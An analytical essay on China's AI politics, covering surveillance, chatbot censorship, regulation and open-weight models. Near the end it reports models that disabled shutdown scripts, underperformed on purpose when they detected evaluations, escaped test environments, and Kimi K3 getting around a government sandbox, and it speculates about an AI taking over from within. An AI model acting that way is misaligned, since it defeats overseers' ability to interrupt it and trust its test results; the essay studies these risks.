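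The policy cycles that Singer and Sheehan trace are a more serious challenge to the regime-first view, because Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so the economy looked strong enough to withstand a crackdown. Leaders who put control strictly first would not wait for such conditions before tightening it, and they would not loosen it as soon as growth fell. The leaders also may not have known in 2021 how much they were giving up, so a loss of a trillion dollars does not prove that they would have accepted that loss in advance.

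This contradicts the strict version of the view but fits the looser one. Regulators eased their pressure on the companies because the economy was weak, but Ma did not get his votes back, and the state's representatives stayed on company boards. The Party seems willing to bargain over how heavily it regulates business, but much less willing to let a rich founder become powerful enough to defy it.

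### Where the views part

For AI, this view is useful only if it predicts something the other two do not. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Question | Party rule first | Race to AGI | Wide use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which products would officials restrict first? | Those that help people reach or organise a large public | Those that give Chinese know-how to foreigners | Those that make customers distrust AI |
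| What if a leading lab grew too independent? | The state would take a share of control, even if the lab slowed down | The lab would keep its freedom while it advanced | Officials would mind little if its models stayed cheap and available |
| Would Beijing accept an AI whose reasoning officials cannot inspect? | Only away from the public and from political decisions | Yes, if it were the most capable | Yes, where it worked reliably |

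China's regulation of AI products mostly supports the regime-first view. The first detailed rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, both of which can reach millions of people at once. Chatbots are harder to fit to this view. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to fear them less than social media, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. If a chatbot reveals something about the Tiananmen massacre, only that user sees the answer. People who see a viral post also know that others have seen it, and they need that knowledge to organise. The regulator accepted filings for 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

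DeepSeek shows how Beijing treats an independent lab. It began as a hedge fund's side project and at first refused outside money, partly to keep its distance from the state. After its R1 model became famous in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Lin also describes Manus, an AI company that Meta bought for $2 billion in December 2025. Four months later, Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the sale, the first time they had used their foreign investment review to reverse a completed deal.

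Both cases fit the regime-first view, but they fit the race view about as well. A government that cared only about beating the United States would also guard its best engineers and stop Meta from buying a promising company. Lin thinks DeepSeek turned to state investors mainly because they could provide computing power, which suggests that it needed little political pressure to do so. Neither case involved a founder who had publicly defied the Party, as Ma had. If a lab's founder did so, and officials removed the founder knowing that the lab would fall behind, that would be strong evidence that the government puts Party rule first.

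Chinese officials already accept some AI that they cannot inspect. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, yet regulators have approved hundreds of them after testing their outputs. Such testing may be enough for censorship, because a censor needs to know what a chatbot will say but not why. It would not be enough for a system that advised the Politburo or directed police, because the system could pass every test and still mislead its users. The regime-first view predicts that Beijing would keep a model it could not inspect out of those jobs, even if that model outperformed every model it could inspect. The view is much less clear about whether a company could use the same model in a laboratory to design chips.

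### What would count against the view

Critics can fairly object that this view explains a crackdown and its reversal equally well, so it cannot predict which will come next. On this view, Beijing is protecting the Party when it punishes internet companies, and also when it stops punishing them, because unemployed graduates might protest. The second explanation has some basis, since crowds demonstrated against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

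The view can be tested if its defenders separate direct control from what helps the Party indirectly. Direct control means deciding what people can publish and organise, who runs the most powerful companies, and whether officials can stop an AI system. Growth and good chips help the Party too, but defenders have to treat them as things Beijing might give up to keep direct control. If the view is right, Beijing will refuse a large gain in growth or capability when it would require a serious loss of direct control.

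It would count against this view if regulators knowingly let a popular Chinese model discuss Tiananmen because the filters made it worse at mathematics, or if they allowed uncensored American chatbots into the country because companies needed them. It would also count against it if a founder attacked the Party's AI policy in public and kept control of a leading lab because nobody else could run it. Gao's version would fail if Beijing gave foreign inspectors access to politically sensitive data in return for a safety agreement.

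One episode counts slightly against this view. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and model output. Scholars and companies objected that this would hinder China's effort to catch up, and the final rules in July were softer. Officials therefore relaxed a content requirement when it threatened development. However, nobody could have met the standard they dropped, and they still required models to reflect "core socialist values".

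Political filtering has not kept Chinese models from coming close to the frontier, so Beijing has not yet had to sacrifice much political control or AI capability for the sake of the other. The hardest test of the regime-first view would be whether officials kept the filters after learning that they had set China's best lab back six months against its American competitors.

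## Does AI strengthen or weaken the Party's hold on power?

So far AI has probably strengthened the Party more than weakened it. The best evidence is on facial recognition, which seems to reduce protests where the police have bought a lot of it. AI helps leaders less in finding out what people think, and it may yet put enough young people out of work to cause unrest.

### Facial recognition and protest

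In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues tested whether AI helps an autocratic government suppress unrest, and whether that government's purchases help AI companies innovate. If both are true, autocracy and AI can keep strengthening each other.

The economists needed data on local unrest, local police purchases and the companies' software. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people. The economists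 measured innovation by counting the new software that companies must register with the industry ministry.

Police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

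This link might not be causal, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. To address this, the economists predicted local unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and looked only at the predicted unrest. They used weather because a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has no obvious effect on whether the police sign a software contract a few months later. The estimated rise in purchases was even larger with this method, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

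Showing that the technology works is harder, because police buy the most of it where unrest is worst, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The economists therefore looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and found that it had a smaller effect where the police already owned more of the software. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one standard deviation rise in protest-friendly weather went with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the figure was about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together halved the effect of the weather, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local governments.

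The purchases also helped the companies. The economists followed firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Winning a police contract also roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export. Both gains probably came from the money the contracts brought and the access they gave to huge collections of faces for training software. Firms that never won a contract did not seem to suffer. The advantage falls to about four products in a stricter comparison with firms that won civilian government contracts in similar places, after adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract.

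The finding about purchases is better supported than the finding about protests. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the effect on unrest is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The police also chose where to install AI, so something else about those places could explain part of the result. News reports miss many protests because of censorship, although the economists got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which the authorities probably censor to different degrees. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

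Their data also end before the largest recent test, in late 2022, when crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, many of them holding blank sheets of paper. According to ASPI, police later traced protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and visited them at home with warnings. Surveillance may therefore be more effective at deterring people from protesting again than at preventing a first protest.

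The benefit to companies probably does not extend to language models. Police footage is excellent for training facial recognition software but of little use for teaching a chatbot to write code. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) predicted that China's progress in AI would depend on whether the benefit of surveillance data outweighed the damage that censorship does to creativity. Chinese language models have since come close to the frontier, trained mostly on text that companies anywhere could collect. Surveillance data was therefore probably not the reason for their success, and the damage from censorship evidently did not prevent it.

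### Language models for police, prosecutors and censors

Chinese police collect far more footage and records than officers can review. Cities have tried to solve this with "city brains", systems that connect cameras, sensors and government databases. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 the city announced it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to help process the data, and many local police forces made similar announcements that year. A town in Shanghai's Pudong district had earlier ordered software from Baidu that would penalise illegal parking and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms".

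ASPI collected these cases from Chinese purchasing documents and official media, and it warns that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what the systems can do. Even so, the documents show that local governments want the same system to handle both parking and protests.

Shanghai's prosecutors let AI check their own decisions. Since 2023 they have trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and the system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor decides against it, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send a form to a superior. In both examples, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model, in a country whose courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

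Such a system controls officials as well as defendants. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, lists control over officials among AI's main advantages for autocrats, because a ruler's own agents may be lazy, corrupt or disloyal. In Shanghai, a superior can now find lenient prosecutors without reading every file. The danger is that officials will defer to the system even when it is wrong. Early versions of a policing system in Xinjiang wrongly marked some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

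AI has spread through the rest of the justice system too. In Shenzhen it helps judges draft rulings in civil and commercial cases, and the court wants to extend it to all cases. Anhui province says its system cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing common offences by 50 to 70%. Prison officials in Fujian said in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to combine inmates' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments into profiles that predict their behaviour.

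AI already does most of the censorship in China. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems that scan text, pictures and video within seconds, and they sell versions to smaller companies that have to police their own users. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) gives an example of this censorship reaching private messages. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

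Companies still need human censors. ASPI examined more than 100 job advertisements for them and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and the ability to spot online trends, and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Software screens content in bulk, while people judge satire, coded language and newly sensitive topics. Their corrections help train the software, and ASPI expects future AI to need much less human help.

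The government is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, so it can monitor what minorities say in text, audio and video. Companies had little reason to build these for such small markets. If the models work, the state will be able to follow conversations that have been relatively hard to monitor.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

Software that gauges people's opinions depends on their honesty, and repression makes people less honest. Facial recognition doesn't have this problem, because it can identify people whether they are frightened or contented.

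Rulers had this problem long before AI. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that a ruler who punishes dissent soon finds it hard to learn what people really think, and may be unpleasantly surprised. This is why authoritarian governments run opinion polls whose results only officials can see, and set up offices where people can bring complaints.

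The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a state represses, the worse its AI gets at recognising dissent. To train software to recognise forbidden posts, a social media company has to show it many examples of posts that censors would delete and posts that they would leave alone. But people who fear punishment write fewer forbidden posts, and they disguise the ones they do write with puns and nicknames. The software therefore has less to learn from, and what it has is misleading.

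Yang originally called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and tested it with an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression. This inaccuracy would presumably do the most damage in a crisis, when many people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves.

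China could try to fill the gap with posts from countries where people speak freely. According to the Journal of Democracy's summary of an October 2023 article by Eddie Yang, autocracies have the advantage in AI for roughly this reason, because they can take data from democracies while democracies absorb data that repression has spoiled. But Law points out that Chinese users' coded language looks little like political argument on X or Facebook, and that in studies that simulated this remedy, it did not make up for the biased domestic data. Yang also doubts that better algorithms, more computing power or more data would be enough.

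Language models have probably weakened the argument since 2023. Older censorship software learned mainly from examples labelled for censorship. A large language model is trained on a very wide range of text, including jokes, irony and criticism of governments, so a censor can describe a new taboo in a sentence and ask the model to find posts that break it. The model may still miss a pun that appeared an hour ago, as many human censors would.

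Chatbots could also help the state by giving its leaders the honest information that fear has removed from social media. People who would never criticise the government in public may tell an AI assistant that they have lost their savings or hate their local officials. This would work only while people trusted the assistant, and a few well-known arrests based on chat records would teach them to be careful there too.

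The state's success at suppressing protest creates a similar difficulty. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing by revealing what local governments would rather hide. If facial recognition stops villagers from protesting after officials steal their land, the central government may not find out about the theft.

It is also unclear whether AI has made political control cheaper. A Taiwanese military institute estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official defence budget of 1,189.9 billion. Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, doesn't know whether AI has since cut the bill much, but hopes that a slowing economy and the continued need for human censors will strain the system. That hope may bias the forecast. The government already spends so much on its own survival that it would probably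 cut other spending first.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to say

A chatbot that answers political questions honestly would give people information that censors have spent decades removing. Researchers have measured how well Chinese companies keep their chatbots from doing so.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

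Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

Two results suggest that Chinese companies deliberately restrict their models, and that training on censored text is not the only cause. If it were, the models should answer much more frankly in English than in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that answers were franker in English, but that the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also behaved much more like the American ones on 30 less sensitive political topics. ChatGLM, the most talkative of the four Chinese models, came out before China's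 rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which also fits deliberate restriction, although one model proves little. Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove that regulation is the cause.

Three of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year, according to the study's supplement. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the Chinese models of late 2026. In 2025, ASPI asked several models to describe 200 images and explain their meaning. The images included pictures of Tiananmen, the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Party leaders, along with harmless ones for comparison.

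Much of the censorship in two Chinese models that ASPI tested evidently comes from filters that the companies put around them, and the rest is in the models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL answered fewer than 30% of requests about sensitive pictures on Alibaba's own international cloud service. On an American company's service, the same model answered 98% of requests in English, 80% in simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and 65% in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Zhipu's GLM answered nearly everything on an American host, but on Zhipu's own service it refused every request about pictures of Party leaders.

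Whether censorship makes Chinese AI less capable depends partly on how it is applied. A company can put a filter around a model without making the model worse at mathematics, and a foreign customer can run an open-weight version without the filter. Restrictions trained into the model could do more harm, though so far they have not kept Chinese models from coming close to the frontier.

They do cause some problems for users. On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered only 85% of requests about a set of pictures, most of which showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the 2020 protests by Indian farmers. On the American host, it answered all of them. A filter that treats any crowd with banners as dangerous would be a nuisance to a news agency or an insurer, and a more serious problem for an official who wanted an accurate account of why people were protesting.

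Chinese official language also appears in the output of foreign models. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. This may give the Party some influence over what foreigners read about China, but it helps the Party less at home, where most people use Chinese chatbots.

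### Rumours made with AI

The best-known Chinese cases of AI-made rumours look more like petty fraud than the work of the "hostile forces" that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, blames for political ones. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write several versions of a false story that a train crash had killed nine people. He wanted the advertising income from the clicks. A year later police publicised the case of a company in Jiangxi province that had produced thousands of AI-written articles a day, including one about an explosion in Xi'an that never happened. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-made picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely on Chinese social media.

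None of these stories led to street protests, but they show how easily one person can invent a disaster. Disasters are politically sensitive because they make people ask whether officials are competent or are hiding something. A country where the press often does conceal things is probably more vulnerable to such stories, since people have less reason to believe an official denial.

AI fakes can also help the authorities. Once people know that a convincing video may be false, an official can dismiss a real video of police violence as AI-generated. Fake videos seem a weaker threat to the Party than Chen suggests, because organising a protest requires people to trust one another and agree on what happened, and a flood of invented stories makes both harder.

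### Jobs

Unemployment could do the Party more damage than rumours. After youth unemployment passed 21% in June 2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate for several months and then excluded students from the count. On the new measure, the rate for people aged 16 to 24 was 18.9% in August 2025. The two figures are not comparable, but both are high, and many of the unemployed young people have degrees.

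AI cannot have caused much of the 2023 peak in youth unemployment, because Chinese companies had not yet opened their chatbots to the general public. The property slump, the crackdown on internet and tutoring companies and record numbers of graduates are better explanations. But AI may make unemployment worse by taking over the routine office work that graduates usually start with, including censorship. Most of the reviewer jobs in ASPI's sample were open to new graduates, and more than 3,000 staffing companies supply such workers. If AI replaces them, censorship will improve, but more graduates will be unemployed, including former reviewers who know exactly what the Party censors.

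Chinese labour law gives some protection to people who already have jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data for a company until it automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal because adopting AI was, in their view, the company's own business decision and not the kind of unforeseeable change that lets an employer end a contract. A ruling like this makes it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but it doesn't help graduates who are never hired, and the Party worries most about young people looking for a first job.

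In AI Plus, the State Council told officials to assess AI's risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. A mayor who has to choose between protecting jobs and meeting the programme's adoption target will find adoption much easier to report. But a large layoff would be harder to explain to Beijing than a missed target.

Better policing could offset some of the unrest that job losses might cause. In the facial recognition study, a larger stock of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. If the same proportion held for unemployment, which is a big assumption, job losses one-third larger would cancel the benefit. People who have lost a career also have stronger reasons to take risks than people who protest when the weather is good.

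### If the state no longer needed people

Every government relies on people who could refuse to cooperate. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters, and a military court sent him to prison. Other commanders obeyed, but the leaders could not have been certain beforehand that they would. An obedient AGI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials without the risk of refusal.

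This has already happened to a small degree. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Feldstein says AI makes surveillance considerably cheaper than older methods. Today's systems still leave decisions to people, so the police need fewer officers but depend more on the skilled ones who remain.

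The Party also needs tax revenue from an economy that depends on educated people willing to work, start companies and have children. This gives the public some influence even without elections. If AGI did most of the work, the government could live on income from data centres and automated factories, as some monarchies live on oil. It could then ignore people whose labour it did not need. It could also look after them, as oil monarchies often do because generous handouts cost less than unrest, but the rulers alone would decide.

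AGI could entrench dictatorship in China while weakening the Communist Party, because it would benefit whoever controlled it, and that may not be the Party. The Party governs through its roughly 100 million members, so AI that made officials unnecessary would make most of the Party unnecessary too. Politburo members and provincial leaders matter today partly because the general secretary cannot run the country without them. If a small group around one leader could run it with AI instead, the others would lose their influence, so they would have good reason to stop the project or seize control of it first.

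Companies are a less likely threat. A firm whose AI ran the police and the tax offices would have far more leverage than Jack Ma did. But the Party controls the courts, the army and the electricity supply, and has shown it will act against a founder who seems too powerful. Its position would be weaker if AI advanced so fast that the state came to rely on a laboratory's system before officials understood it, because they would still need the engineers even if they arrested the founder.

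The hardest problem for the Party would be an AI that it could not understand. This would be a worse form of Yang's dilemma. An AI adviser trained on censored text might see few complaints in its training data and tell the Politburo that people were content. One trained on uncensored text would give better advice, but it would also have absorbed every argument against the Party, and nobody could yet be sure how that would affect its behaviour.

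Human officers and officials decide individually whether to obey, and General Xu commanded only one army when he refused. If thousands of AI officers and officials ran on the same model, one flaw or hidden instruction could turn them all against the Party at once. AGI would probably make a popular uprising much less likely to succeed, but it would make a takeover from within more dangerous, whether by a rival leader, a few engineers or the AI itself.

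## Do China's controls on AI hold when they slow its companies down?

China's binding rules on AI so far mostly restrict what chatbots say in public. A government that feared powerful AI might also restrict how companies build it. The rules are strict about political content but place few requirements on laboratories that don't release their models. Officials have usually softened or delayed proposed rules that threatened to slow Chinese companies down. Since the summer of 2026, there has been one partial exception, for models that can help hackers.

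### What a company must do to release a chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the internet regulator, the CAC, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in China. Companies have to assess the safety of a service before launch if it could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes nearly any chatbot. They file the results with the CAC's office in their province, which passes them to Beijing.

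A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the tests. The company takes a sample of its training data, and at least 96% of the sample has to be safe. It then asks the model questions meant to draw out forbidden answers, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. 24.KG, a Kyrgyz news site summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that unsafe material includes incitement to subvert the state, violence and discrimination, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek helped prepare the standard.

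The model also has to answer a second set of questions, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it fails if it refuses more than 5% of them. A company therefore cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses all questions about politics.

Besides these tests of the model, companies have duties that apply to the public service built on it. Since September 2025, they have had to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file. They must also handle complaints, and stop and report illegal output. A company that builds an app on a model the CAC has already approved goes through a shorter local registration.

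The 2023 measures set no fines of their own. Officials can punish a company under other laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity, or issue a warning and suspend the service. For a start-up that depends on one chatbot, a suspension would probably hurt more than a fine.

These controls apply only once a company offers something to the public. A laboratory can train a model of any ability and let its own staff use it, even to design the next model, without filing anything under the 2023 measures. Zhipu could run its two-year self-improvement project this way. General laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply, but they were not written to deal with models that deceive the people testing them.

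### What the regulator gave up in 2023

The CAC's first draft of these measures, from April 2023, was much harsher than the final version, which came out three months later, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, but with an express exemption for companies, universities and laboratories that don't serve the public |
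| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't happen again | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
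| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Companies must collect real names | No separate clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None where no other law applies |
| Political values | Output must reflect core socialist values | Kept |

A language model can produce illegal sentences in countless ways, and meeting the retraining deadline for each one would have left a company with less computing power to build a better model. The drafters dropped the deadline but kept the duty to remove the content, which a company can often do with a filter that needs little computing power.

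The exemption for internal work matters more for frontier AI. In 2023 it mainly reassured universities and companies that they could experiment. Since then, models have become useful for AI research, so the work the CAC exempted now includes some of the most dangerous kinds.

### A partial return to control

The policy cycles that Singer and Sheehan trace explain the 2023 retreat well, because Chinese AI was behind and the economy was weak. By 2026 the economy was still weak, but Chinese models were close to the frontier. The same pattern would predict a policy between loosening and tightening controls, which is roughly what happened.

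The general AI law is the clearest example of a planned control that stalled. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. A single law could have given regulators power over the models themselves, whoever used them. Broader AI legislation was still at an early stage in August 2026, when a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

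China's legislature amended the existing Cybersecurity Law. The new version, which took effect in January 2026, has an article on AI that mostly promises state support for research, training data and computing power. The article also calls for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but doesn't give AI developers specific duties. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious security breaches to 10 million yuan, a small sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

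Narrower rules have advanced faster. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI, such as virtual companions. Services would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over if a user threatened suicide. These rules could reduce the time people spend on the services, but they would not make a model worse at mathematics or coding.

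Rules on agents could slow companies down more. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and said users should keep the final say over its decisions. A developer can show some improvement without changing much. But officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. It would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI, quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If the standard requires a person to approve every important step, Chinese agents will be slower than foreign ones that don't need approval.

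The State Council still seems to want both wider use of AI and control over its risks. At a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 16 October 2026, ministers called for more use of AI throughout the economy and for officials to hold the "safety bottom line", *Lianhe Zaobao* reported. They wanted rules that varied by industry and level of risk, which would let them be strict about hackers without burdening a company that makes software for farms.

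### What the safety framework says about loss of control

The government's most detailed thinking about dangerous AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee, writes it under the CAC's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024.

The 2024 version of TC260's framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. The committee could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things, and it adopted a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also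 found growing concern about the abuse of open models. It describes the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, so the framework may not reflect the Politburo's view.

By 2026 the committee could cite actual cases instead of hypothetical ones. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and models that performed worse on purpose once they detected an evaluation. It also describes models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

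The CAC, China's internet regulator, approves chatbots largely by asking them questions. Its approval is a less reliable guide to how a model will behave afterwards if the model can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. The standard that companies must meet before launching a chatbot covers political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, but it doesn't test whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists a shutdown.

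TC260's framework also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China "human control" effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. That is true of much Chinese regulation, but it doesn't fit the framework's passages on shutdown scripts and faked test results, since a model that its operators can't control is a problem for any government.

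#### Whether any of it binds

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but the framework still has influence through the standards that follow it. According to a column in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, the framework shapes national standards, which shape rules for each industry, which shape what companies do. The question test for chatbots developed in a similar way. TC260 published it as a technical document in early 2024, and it became a national standard the following year. Even that standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants the CAC's approval has to take it seriously.

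The sections on loss of control could gain the same force, and those on agents are probably the closest to doing so. The 2026 framework's appendix on managing agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, for a human to approve high-risk operations, and for the operator to withdraw the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. An inspector could check most of these measures, but it is much harder to set a passing standard for an AI system's honesty.

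### Who tests the most capable models

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of a summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not appear to test models itself, and it could not impose requirements on developers.

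CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all members, have tested models for politically unwelcome output and for dangerous help, such as advice on making toxic chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

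They think several of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs the association largely because it wants to be included in international discussions. That was a fair reading in June 2025, when the association imposed no burden on Chinese developers. Xi's later remarks on loss of control suggest that its members' ideas have reached the leadership, though the leadership could have got those ideas elsewhere.

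Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below their own limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments covering testing and security. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework, with warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these documents carries a legal penalty.

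Outside tests have produced mixed evidence of what the promises achieve. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American and British government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. In August the model got around the sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute. American models had done similar things that summer, so this is not evidence that Moonshot was unusually careless. But Moonshot had already published the model's weights, so it could not correct the copies others had downloaded.

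### Why Beijing likes open weights

Open-weight models are the hardest for a government to control, because a company cannot take them back after releasing them, and neither the company nor the CAC can see who is using them.

Beijing gains a lot from open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps a country short of chips, because developers abroad improve the models for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models whose inner workings are public. Banks, government offices and the army can run the models offline on secret data. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects foreign countries that adopt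 the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models. A manager at Zhipu told ChinaTalk that American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to publish its models to enter the market.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers what might lead Beijing to restrict these models. He doubts that fear of dissidents will. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He worries more about cyberattacks and the use of a model to design a pathogen. But he points out that Chinese systems were already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, so it is hard to say how much a new open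 model would add to the danger.

He also suggests that officials may feel safe because American companies are ahead and should run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop the next Chinese release. This was more comforting when Chinese models were further behind. If the gap is only a few months, officials would have to notice an American accident, understand it and act before a Chinese company published a comparable model.

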